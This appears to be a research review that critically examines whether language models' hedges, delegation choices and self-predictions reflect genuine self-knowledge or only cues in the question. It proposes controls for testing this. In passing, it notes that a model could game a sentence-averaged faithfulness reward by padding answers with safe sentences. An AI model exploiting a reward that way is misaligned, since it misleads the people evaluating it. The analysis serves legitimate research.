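Suppose researchers train a model to hedge where its own answers vary, and it learns to do so. The argument that its hedges now show self-knowledge goes like this:

1. A hedge shows self-knowledge if it depends on the model's own internal state and carries information about its likely success.
2. After training, the model hedges more on answers that it would often contradict if asked again, and those answers are more often wrong.
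3. It does this on questions that were not in the training set, so it isn't repeating memorised labels.
4. It hedges without seeing its other answers, so the information must come from its own processing of the question.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) argues more briefly that a model with calibrated answers to such questions "must know something about what it knows". *Position* (2026) also treats calibration as a form of introspection.

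The fourth premise is the weak one. A model's "own processing" includes noticing that a name is rare or a number is long, which any other model could notice too. The opposing argument starts there:

1. Training rewards the use of any cue that predicts the label.
2. The text of a question contains such cues, as Seo and colleagues showed with a small encoder that saw only the questions.
3. Nothing in the training objective favours internal uncertainty over these cues.
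4. The hedges could therefore improve even if they never depended on the model's uncertainty.

Better hedging is therefore not enough to establish self-knowledge, but the model may still have it. Internal uncertainty may be the easiest cue for the model to use, in which case training would teach the model to rely on it without being designed to.

A learned hedge can still express real uncertainty, since people learn the words for their uncertainty too. The objection about cues remains, though, and it applies to people as well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people were more confident they would remember words printed in large type, although their confidence had no meaningful relation to what they later remembered. Psychologists therefore try to control for such cues before crediting people with metacognition,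 and the same standard is reasonable for models.

Useful controls include testing the model on new topics, comparing questions that look equally difficult, training on shuffled labels, and training on labels from a different model.

### Hedges matched to the model's own disagreement

Eikema and colleagues call their method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). In an invented example, someone asks a model ten times who directed a film. The model names Allen seven times and three other people once each.

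1. Sample the ten answers without adjusting the model's probabilities.
2. For each answer, find the share of the other nine that do not contradict it. For an Allen answer this is 6/9, or 0.67. For each of the three others it is 0.
3. Look up the matching phrase in a fixed list. Here 0.67 gives "likely" and 0 gives "impossible".
4. Add the phrase to the answer. A second model can weave it in ("It is likely that Allen directed the film"), or a template can append it ("It is likely.").
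5. Fine-tune the original model on all ten hedged answers.

Because the training set keeps all ten answers, a model that learned it perfectly would still name Allen 70% of the time, and the only change would be the added hedges.

Eikema and colleagues applied this method to three tuned models, using 5,654 PopQA questions. Faithfulness, the match between wording and self-agreement, was 0.52 or 0.53 with an ordinary prompt and at most 0.59 when the prompt asked for hedges. Training with woven-in hedges raised it to 0.71 for Tülu 3 8B, 0.79 for OLMo 2 7B and 0.78 for OLMo 2 13B.

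Constant hedging can reach 0.75 on this measure, so the scores alone are weak evidence. But the 13B model's hedges were far from constant. It attached "impossible" to 34% of its answers, "very likely" to 8% and "certain" to 2%. (Together, "impossible" and "almost impossible" covered more than half of the answers, which is an odd way to express doubt. Disagreement among the samples means that the model has no settled answer, not that this answer can't be right.)

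The scores could also have risen because the answers changed. If training had made the model repeat one answer every time, plain wording would have become faithful without any improvement in hedging. To check, Eikema and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question before and after training, grouped them by meaning, and computed the total variation distance between the two sets of shares:

$$\text{TVD}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|.$$

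This distance is 0 if every answer $a$ is equally common in both sets and 1 if the sets share no answers. Two batches from the same model also differ by chance, so they used the distance between two such batches as the baseline. After training, the distances stayed close to this baseline, and with appended hedges the answers shifted less than when the original model got a different prompt. The 13B model's accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points on three question sets. The accuracy check is lenient, since it counts "It is impossible that Allen directed it" as correct if the director was Allen.

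In the controls, the 13B model scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA without further training. Both datasets also consist of factual questions, so cues such as the rarity of a name would carry over. Retraining with a different list of phrases gave 0.80, so the result does not depend on the original list.

Some of the sample outputs are more informative about cues. Asked who directed *Anything Else*, the trained model answered Woody Allen in different samples with "certain", "very likely" or "quite likely", but it also answered "Hartman Genus" with "almost impossible". Both answers were to the same question, so its difficulty can't explain why their hedges differed. These are only a few samples, and another model might also rate Hartman Genus as implausible, but Eikema and colleagues could make the same comparison across all their questions.

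### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used rewards instead of fixed examples. The model writes 32 answers to each question and puts a confidence score from 0 to 1 after every sentence. If $c_i$ is the score for sentence $i$ and $g_i$ is the sentence's agreement with the model's other answers, the main reward for an answer of $N$ sentences is

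$$r_{\text{faith}} = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[1-(c_i-g_i)^2\bigr].$$

This has a weight of 12 in the total reward. Being correct and matching confidence to correctness each have a weight of 1, and the rest is for correct formatting. Ordinary reward models often penalise expressed doubt, but this reward penalises it only when it doesn't match the model's disagreement with itself.

Plain reinforcement learning strengthens each answer according to how far its reward exceeds the average of the 32. Metacognitive feedback adds a step. In a separate prompt, the model rates from 0 to 1 how sure it is that its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. Liu and colleagues compare this rating, $F_{\text{pred}}$, with $F_{\text{gold}}$, the share of sentences where $c_i$ and $g_i$ differ by less than 0.1:

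$$Z = 1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2.$$

If an answer's faithfulness reward is above average, the training method multiplies the excess by $1+Z$. For a one-sentence answer with $F_{\text{gold}}=1$, a rating of 0.9 gives a multiplier of 1.99 and a rating of 0.2 gives 1.36. The answer therefore gets more reinforcement when the model rates it more accurately.

The table shows faithfulness after both kinds of training, measured with a version of the earlier score. The reinforcement learning used only PopQA. I averaged the published scores for the other nine tasks, which include maths, science and hallucination detection.

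| Model and training | PopQA | Nine other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Averaged over all ten tasks, metacognitive feedback raised the score from 0.77 to 0.84 for Llama and from 0.51 to 0.83 for Qwen. Part of the large difference for Qwen may be due to gibberish output, which Liu and colleagues often saw with plain reinforcement learning.

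The models had also seen examples from the nine tasks before the reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on about 200 examples from each of the ten tasks, with the measured confidence attached to every sentence. When they skipped this stage, Qwen averaged 0.69 with metacognitive feedback and 0.48 with plain reinforcement learning. The feedback still helped, but much of Qwen's success on the other tasks depended on having seen examples from them.

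It is also unclear whether the gain comes from self-assessment. If a model always rates itself 0.9, $Z$ for one-sentence answers is 0.99 when the stated confidence is faithful and 0.19 when it isn't, so faithful answers get a bonus even though the rating never varies. Liu and colleagues report that self-assessment became more accurate during training, but a fixed rating of 0.9 would also become more accurate as more answers became faithful. A training run with a fixed rating would show how much the model's own judgement contributes.

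Because $r_{\text{faith}}$ is an average over sentences, a model could raise it by adding a safe sentence, such as a restatement of the question, with a confidence of 1. Liu and colleagues penalised answers with too many sentences in an early version of the method, but this didn't help and they dropped it. Instead, they included instructions about length in the first-stage examples and capped answers at 512 tokens during training. The final reward doesn't directly penalise padding.

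The trained model expresses its uncertainty in numbers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then rewrites the answers with hedges that match those numbers. Any self-knowledge in this system is in the numbers, because the style of the hedges comes from another model.

### Training a model to answer "Do you know?"

Park and colleagues trained models on pairs of prompts, each given in a separate conversation. The first prompt was a trivia question, and the second asked whether the model knew the answer, to which it replied yes or no. The model earned one point for a correct answer and another for an accurate yes or no. To train it, they made many copies with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy on both prompts, and moved the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best.

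Park and colleagues measured sensitivity with a version of $d'$ that allows for a general tendency to say yes:

$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = \Phi^{-1}\bigl(P(\text{yes}\mid\text{right})\bigr) - \Phi^{-1}\bigl(P(\text{yes}\mid\text{wrong})\bigr).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. A model scores 0 if its "yes" is unrelated to its accuracy. The five models started between 0.04 and 0.64 and ended between 0.89 and 1.02, close to GPT 5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95). For Qwen2.5-1.5B, sensitivity rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while accuracy stayed near 42%, so the gain is unlikely to come from a change in what the model knew.

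Cues in the questions might explain this result, though. The trained Qwen models had an AUROC of about 0.75, which is within the range that Seo and colleagues' text-only classifier reached for a different model.

To rule out a habit tied to one prompt, Park and colleagues gave the models a single prompt, in a format not used in training, that told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share of questions that the model either answered correctly or appropriately declined rose from 60% to 78%. The skill was therefore not limited to the trained wording, although this share depends both on how well the model distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't and on how readily it declines.

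Their best control for apparent difficulty used FictionalQA, a dataset of questions about invented events. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on half of the question-answer pairs, which raised the model's accuracy from 1.5% to 51.6%. They then trained it to judge its knowledge using only real trivia. On the fictional questions, $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which corresponds to an increase in AUROC from about 0.56 to 0.68 under the bell-curve model.

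General knowledge is little help in guessing which invented facts this model learned, so this is better evidence than transfer to another trivia set. However, the fine-tuning made half of the questions familiar, and the model may recognise a question without checking whether it can recall the answer. The result therefore doesn't quite rule out reliance on familiar cues, although Park and colleagues say it does. But that familiarity comes from this model's own training, and neither a fixed style nor difficulty shared by all models would easily produce the result.

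The same experiment shows that a threshold can hide better sensitivity. The share of fictional questions with an accurate yes-or-no answer fell from 53.9% to 49.0%, even though $d'$ more than tripled.

### A marker in the middle of reasoning

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a special uncertainty marker while it was still reasoning, so that a program could look up information before the model settled on an answer. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. They added a penalty for using the marker more than twice.

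If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the marker raises the expected reward when

$$3.5\,p > 5p-2(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < 0.57.$$

The reward favours an uncertainty marker whenever the model is more likely to be wrong than right, and also when it is slightly more likely to be right. The reward depends on whether answers are correct, not on the model's internal uncertainty, so a model could earn much of it by marking every question on a topic where it usually fails.

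Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with an uncertainty marker rose from 38.0% before training to 58.7% after. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses with a proper final answer line also rose, from 58.9% to 99.9%. If responses without that line were counted as wrong, accuracy among the responses that had it was about 30% before training and 29% after. The higher overall accuracy was therefore probably due to better formatting rather than more knowledge.

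Guo and colleagues also tried prompting the untrained model to use the marker. Based on their figures, the marker then predicts wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.70, while a classifier on the untrained model's hidden states reaches 0.79. The figures for the trained marker are inconsistent and imply values from 0.70 to 0.82. Training may therefore have mostly brought out information the model already had, though some of the untrained model's errors were probably missing answer lines, which could be easier to predict.

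Guo and colleagues then compared the hidden states of the trained and untrained models using centered kernel alignment, a measure that equals 1 when two sets of hidden states have identical geometry. At the marker, the models were similar in the early layers and increasingly different in the late ones. For comparison, they trained another copy to state a numerical confidence after its answer. In that copy, the geometry hardly changed in any layer, although the weight changes in the two copies were similar in size and location. They conclude that confidence training sharpens a structure the model already had, while marker training builds a new internal state.

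The measurement does not fully support the second conclusion. Late layers play a large part in choosing the next token, and the model had to learn to write an unusual string in the middle of a sentence. A simple control would be to train a model to write that string whenever a question mentions a river, which might produce the same late-layer change.

The numerical confidence does carry information about errors. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model with 35.8% accuracy that always stated 35.8% confidence would score 0.358 × 0.642 = 0.23, so the trained model must have varied its confidence in a way that tracked correctness. It is also unclear here whether the model varied its confidence by question type or by its own uncertainty.

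### Labels from another model

The main experiments in these four papers don't include controls with shuffled labels or labels from another model. Using another model's labels would be the sharpest control. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of model A on the same questions and hedging phrases, training one to match A's own uncertainty and the other to match model B's. They would then test which copy's hedges better match A's uncertainty on new topics.

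| Labels | Same mix of phrases | Topic and shared difficulty | Uncertainty specific to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B's | Roughly | Mostly | No |
| Shuffled | Yes | No | No |

Shuffling the labels destroys every link between question and label. If training on A's own labels works better than training on shuffled ones, the model has learned something about the questions, but perhaps only that medical questions are hard. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a milder version of this control, which adds noise to the confidence scores used for training. Testing on new topics leaves general cues such as rare names in place, and matching questions by difficulty works only if researchers can measure difficulty well. Training on B's labels keeps most of the shared cues, and researchers don't have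 to list them.

The comparison has to focus on questions where the models' results differ. With the overlap that Ashuach and colleagues found, two models would have the same result on about 800 of 1,000 factual questions. Suppose a trained model's hedges match its own errors on 75% of the 1,000. That could mean 640 matches on those 800 questions and 110 on the other 200, where the match rate would be only 55%, close to guessing.

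A could still learn from its own labels that it is bad at sport, a fact specific to A that another model could learn just as well from the same labels. To account for this, researchers can also train B on A's labels and test whether A predicts itself better than B predicts A.

Researchers have run this last comparison for predictions of correctness. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar tie when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own or each other's behaviour. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behaviour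 more than other models' explanations do. None of these experiments trained models to hedge. The nearest precedent may be Cheng and colleagues' work on refusals, because they built training data separately for each model and list the source of the data among the factors they varied.

Using invented facts would make the test much stronger. Researchers could teach half of FictionalQA to one copy of a model and the other half to a second copy, so that the copies knew different things but the questions in both halves looked equally hard to an outsider. If a copy trained on its own labels hedged on the half it had never learned, and a copy trained on the other's labels did not, topic and shared difficulty could not explain the difference.

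## Tests that do not rely on the model's wording

Psychologists can't ask animals how sure they are, so they study animal metacognition by offering a choice. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes an experiment in which a rodent smells a mixture of two odours and turns left or right depending on which is stronger. It can then wait for a delayed reward or leave and start a new trial. If it leaves more often after wrong turns, it has some information about its errors, or at least about how hard the mixture was to judge.

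Researchers can give language models the same kind of test by assigning a meaning to a response. For instance, answering with the letter T might hand the question to a teammate. The model then can't succeed by repeating a hedge from its training, but its choice could still depend on how hard the question looks, and training could still make it reluctant to choose T.

### Answering or delegating

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested 17 models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and obscure factual ones (SimpleQA), each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. Each model first answered the questions normally. It then played a "delegate game", in which the prompt showed 50 other questions and which of them a teammate had answered correctly. For each new question, the model could answer or delegate to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as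 possible between them.

A model that monitors itself should keep the questions it can answer. But a model that delegates whatever looks hard will also do fairly well, so Ackerman used partial correlations, which remove the part of a relation that other variables explain. If $X$ is the choice, $Y$ is whether the model's original answer was right, and $Z$ is visible difficulty, the partial correlation is

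$$r_{XY\cdot Z} = \frac{r_{XY}-r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}}.$$

If the choice correlates at 0.3 with correctness and 0.5 with difficulty, and difficulty correlates at 0.6 with correctness, then the partial correlation between choice and correctness is 0, because difficulty explains all of their correlation. Ackerman controlled for topic, type of answer, human difficulty ratings, question length and the share of characters that weren't letters. Where token probabilities were available, the controls also included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

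Many models had a significant partial correlation on at least one question set, but few did on all four, and the highest value was 0.3. A model that gets half the questions right and delegates half would have a correlation of 0.3 if it kept 65% of the questions it can answer and 35% of those it can't, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. Newer models generally did better.

Ackerman also measured the partial correlation between the choice and the entropy of the model's original answer, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more options. The correlation reached almost 0.5 in the best model. This is the more direct evidence that the choice depends on internal uncertainty, because the correlation can be high even if that uncertainty predicts errors poorly.

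Delegation was also a better measure than asking models how confident they were. In most comparisons, it followed entropy more closely than stated confidence did, and visible cues less closely. Those cues still affected delegation, often as much as correctness or entropy did, and models misused some of them. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

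These controls cover only the cues that Ackerman measured. A question could look hard to every language model for some other reason, and a model that delegated it on that basis in the delegate game would appear to have self-knowledge. All 17 models answered the same questions, so adding the other models' results as a control would be an easy way to check for this.

A model might also delegate without monitoring anything, simply because no answer is more probable than the letter T. Ackerman tested this with a version of the game in which the model first chose whether to delegate, and answered only when it saw the question again. The models that had done well in the main game generally still showed the effect, though it was smaller.

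### A reluctance to delegate

Training can still change how readily a model delegates. In 15 of 16 tests, OpenAI's models had a significant bias toward answering rather than delegating, given how good their teammate was. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Others, including Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, delegated too much in earlier tests with the same game, reported in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*

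Ackerman suggests that RLHF gave the models these "personalities". The differences between companies' models fit this idea, but the models also differ in size and training data, and the study tested no base models.

The bias matters because a high threshold can hide sensitivity, as it can with hedges. Suppose the model in the earlier bell-curve example gets half the questions right. If it delegates whenever uncertainty exceeds 0.5, it delegates 69% of the questions it would get wrong and 31% of the others, for a correlation of 0.38. If a reluctance to delegate raises the threshold to 2, these rates fall to 16% and 2%, and the correlation drops to 0.24. A trained habit can therefore lower the score in the delegate game, even though the game doesn't rely on the model's wording.

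Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet got more questions right by delegating than either it or its teammate would have alone. It gained 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

### Avoiding an answer it can't see

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is given a question it has answered before and told that its answer was wrong, but the prompt leaves out that answer. To change its answer reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said.

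Some answers change just because the prompt is different, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the earlier response had been "lost in transmission". The score is the extra rate of change as a share of the largest possible increase:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{change rate in game}-\text{change rate with neutral prompt}}{1-\text{change rate with neutral prompt}}.$$

If a model changes 20% of its answers with the neutral prompt and 44% in the game, its lift is 0.3. Many of the newer models had a positive lift, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

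A model could also raise its lift by guessing, picking implausible options or answering more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results that none of these strategies could explain on both multiple-choice sets. When GPT-4o changed its answer, for example, it moved to its original second choice 43.5% of the time on science questions and 73.1% on factual ones, compared with a third by chance. OpenAI's models did best at this game despite their reluctance to delegate, which suggests the two games measure different abilities.

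A model could also pass these checks without self-knowledge if, when told its answer was wrong, it avoided whichever option looked most obvious. Models often give the same answers as each other, so that option would usually be its own earlier answer. Looking only at questions where the model's first answer was unusual would help to distinguish this strategy from self-knowledge.

The models were also more likely to change an answer when they had been uncertain about it. If they were working out their earlier answer and avoiding it, they should have succeeded most often when they had been most certain.

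### Changing confidence from inside

Correlations can't show that confidence causes a model to withhold an answer. To test for a causal effect, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues changed a model's hidden states while keeping the question the same (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026).

Researchers gave models 1,000 four-option questions based on SimpleQA and measured each model's confidence as the probability of its chosen answer, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain, with a standardised effect about ten times that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or any feature of the question's meaning. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally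 likely to answer or abstain.

However, a model's choice to abstain can depend strongly on its confidence and still predict its errors poorly. Abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, from 63.7% when it had to answer every question to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. Assuming the option to abstain didn't otherwise change its answers, GPT-4o abstained on about 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right, which gives an AUROC of only 0.55.

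For the causal test, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, and subtracted the average hidden state of the weak group from that of the strong group. Adding this difference to the model's hidden states should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make the model less confident. On 500 new questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without any change, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence.

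This large effect fits one prediction of the self-knowledge explanation, that changing the model's state should change its behaviour on the same question. But the direction came from a contrast between answering and abstaining, so it may represent readiness to abstain as much as confidence in the answer.

The same problem affects Kumaran and colleagues' analysis of how the change worked. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a shift in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But their measure of the confidence shift includes the probability of the abstention option. Since the model abstains when that option is the most probable, the measure almost has to predict abstention.

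In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of just 46%. The original prompt hardly affected Gemma, so the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

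Even without a stated level, abstention rates for the four main models ranged from 27% to 82%, and the researchers dropped a Llama model because it abstained only 4% of the time. They list RLHF as one possible cause of these differences. The instructions could also have interacted with trained caution, because they warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

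### Ratings that predict commitment

Kumaran found that models' stated confidence in an answer predicted whether they would stand by it better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. If stated confidence is an estimate of whether the answer is right, it should mainly predict correctness. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, so that an imaginary user would see it, or to reply "I don't know".

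Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The probability of the chosen option predicted both about equally well. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, this probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 versus 0.51 to 0.68.

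The later choice was a weak guide to correctness too. Models abstained more often after wrong answers in every case, but only by 3 to 26 percentage points, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.63. That range includes the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues found for hedges in ordinary answers. Replacing words with a choice makes a test easier to interpret, but does not necessarily give better information about correctness.

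Kumaran recognises that the gap of 0.16 could arise simply because a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some threshold. Confidence would then predict abstention better than correctness, even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could predict. For the models without reasoning, the remainder predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with a median of 0.49. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a separate readiness to commit, because leftover noise should predict neither abstention nor correctness.

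That last step doesn't follow. Let stated confidence be $R = T + \varepsilon$, where $T$ is real evidence about correctness and $\varepsilon$ is noise, and suppose the model abstains when $R$ is below its median. Removing $T$ leaves $\varepsilon$, which is unrelated to correctness but helped determine the choice. If both parts are normally distributed and $\varepsilon$ has a correlation of $\rho$ with $R$, its AUROC for predicting abstention is

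$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

When $T$ and $\varepsilon$ vary equally, $\rho = 0.71$ and the AUROC is 0.83. So a noisy estimate of correctness produces the same pattern as a separate readiness to commit, as long as the same noise affects both the rating and the choice. In some cases the remainder predicted correctness slightly worse than chance. Independent noise would not explain this, but the effect was inconsistent.

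The result still shows that ratings and choices share a factor that has little to do with correctness, which could be an error in the model's self-assessment or a trained tendency to stand by certain kinds of answer. Kumaran suggests that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning might reward signals that regulate caution without tying them to correctness, but did not test this idea.

The hidden states of Gemma 4 31B suggest when the signal arises. A probe applied just after the model had answered, and before it was told it could abstain, predicted its later choice with an AUROC of 0.94 and the correctness of its answer with an AUROC of 0.66. These figures were only 0.68 and 0.53 at the end of the question, where the probes for tool necessity were also applied. The question's visible difficulty therefore explains little of the signal. The answer's appearance might explain more, since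 another model could also recognize an odd answer.

Kumaran also used these states to build a direction for stated confidence, and removed what it shared with the direction for option probability. Pushing Gemma 4 toward low confidence along this direction made it abstain more often. This is better causal evidence than the earlier experiment provided, because the direction came from states in which the model had no option to abstain.

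### Knowledge specific to one model

None of these tests checks whether a model knows more about its own abilities than about those of other models. By contrast, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) says a model has individuated metacognition if, without attempting a particular question, it can assess its own ability to answer it beyond what a signal shared between models explains.

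In a hypothetical test, models A and B predict whether they will answer each of 100 questions correctly, then try to answer them.

| Questions | Who gets them right | Who expects to |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Both | Both |
| 20 | Neither | Neither |
| 5 | Only A | Only A |
| 5 | Only A | Only B |
| 5 | Only B | Only B |
| 5 | Only B | Only A |

Model A's predictions of its own success match its results on 90 questions, for an AUROC of 0.88. But they predict model B's results exactly as well. On 20 questions, only one of the models predicts its own success, and that model is the one that succeeds on just 10 of them. Both models' predictions track how hard the questions are and contain no information specific to the model making them.

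Moran and Whiting measure this with pairwise calibration. For each question, they subtract B's yes-or-no expectation from A's, and B's result from A's. They then compute the rank correlation between the two sets of differences (Kendall's $\tau$, adjusted for ties). The correlation is 0 in this example and would be 1 if each model's expectations had matched its own results on the 20 disputed questions.

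They tested 20 models on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, maths and scientific programming. The average $\tau$ was highest, at 0.072, on the competition problems in MATH. It was 0.037 on SQuAD's factual questions, after they removed the supporting passages, and 0.025 on the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH.

Even these small values need not reflect self-knowledge. If a weak model has low confidence on every question and a strong model has high confidence on every question, $\tau$ will be positive even though neither model's confidence varies between questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

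The models mostly agreed about which factual questions were hard. A single difficulty score for each SQuAD question explained about 55% of the variation in the models' underlying confidence, and the models differed mainly in how difficult a question had to be before they said no. A similar score explained about 68% of the variation in their performance. The two scores correlated at 0.59 across all questions, but only 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all models agreed. The models' shared sense of difficulty was therefore not very accurate on the questions where it would have been most useful.

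### Solving the problem to see whether one can

The exception on MATH came from reasoning models. When asked whether they could solve a problem, many of these models solved it before answering. Pairwise calibration was highest between a reasoning model and an ordinary one (median 0.129) and was not significant between two reasoning models or two ordinary ones.

Moran and Whiting's definition excludes attempting the problem, because the model then uses its ability instead of assessing it. For a user, an attempt is a good way to find out whether the model can solve the problem, but it makes the model's confidence, like the length of its trace, partly a product of working through the problem. The lack of a signal between two reasoning models is more troubling, because their confidence should have differed if both attempted the problem and only one succeeded. A model may not notice that its answer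 is wrong, but there were also fewer pairs of reasoning models in which to detect an effect.

To check whether a single yes or no was too crude, Moran and Whiting picked a typical model for each benchmark (two for SQuAD) and asked it 20 times per question. They compared its rate of yes answers with the average verdict of all the models, and with a simple classifier trained on features of the question and of the reasoning the model wrote before its verdict. These features included length and counts of words such as "maybe", "because", "wait" and "stuck". The table shows the AUROC of each method for predicting whether the model was correct.

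| Benchmark and model | Its own verdicts | All models' average verdict | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
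| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

The average verdict beat the model's own in every row except MMLU-Pro, where the two were nearly equal. Part of this advantage comes from averaging, which cancels individual errors, but a model with much private knowledge of its abilities should have been harder to beat.

The classifier won in four of the seven rows. It had the advantage of learning from examples of the model's mistakes, and on LegalBench the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.662. Still, the text a model writes while judging itself can contain information missing from its verdict, so discarding the wording removes a source of confusion but sometimes also useful evidence.

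### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that models had a clear advantage in predicting themselves. They trained a model to answer questions about its own hypothetical output, such as what the second character would be or whether the output would be an even number. They then trained other models on the same facts about the first model. If only the training examples mattered, the first model should have had no consistent advantage.

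On new types of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, so the advantage in self-prediction doesn't come from one model being stronger. More training examples didn't close the gap.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about hypothetical output. Where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had not just memorised facts about itself.

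They suggest that the model internally computes the answer it would give and then reads off the second character. That would explain why self-prediction failed for properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review. But computing an answer doesn't reveal whether it is right. Predicting whether Llama would change its answer when challenged is closer to a test of reliability, and there Llama was correct about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was correct about Llama 76.5% of the time.

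Binder and colleagues found little ability to self-predict before this training. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models for this ability without giving them any special training. They asked the models which of two sentences was more grammatical, or which of two words was the better continuation, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the same text.

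Song and colleagues found that a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to other models. Some models differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training, and their replies predicted each other's probabilities about as well as their own. Song and colleagues argue that Binder and colleagues did not control for this similarity, so a close relative of Llama might have predicted it nearly as well as it predicted itself.

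This criticism is fair against the claim that models have private knowledge, but weaker against the idea that they consult their own states. A near copy would compute nearly the same answer, so it could predict the original even if both were using their own internal computations. Comparing a model with near copies also leaves little room for a self-advantage to appear, for the same reason that agreement between models can hide one.

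Ashuach and colleagues dealt with that problem by testing probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the full test sets, a probe of a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over a probe of another model's. Where the models disagreed, it had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none on maths. The factual advantage was significant for all three models and all three factual datasets.

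### Whether the results conflict

The studies with positive results and those with negative ones mostly tested different things.

| Study | What the test measures | Must the model beat other models? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman | Whether delegation follows correctness, with visible cues controlled | No | Partial correlation of up to 0.3 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Whether changing hidden states changes abstention | No | From 66.5% to 7.0% |
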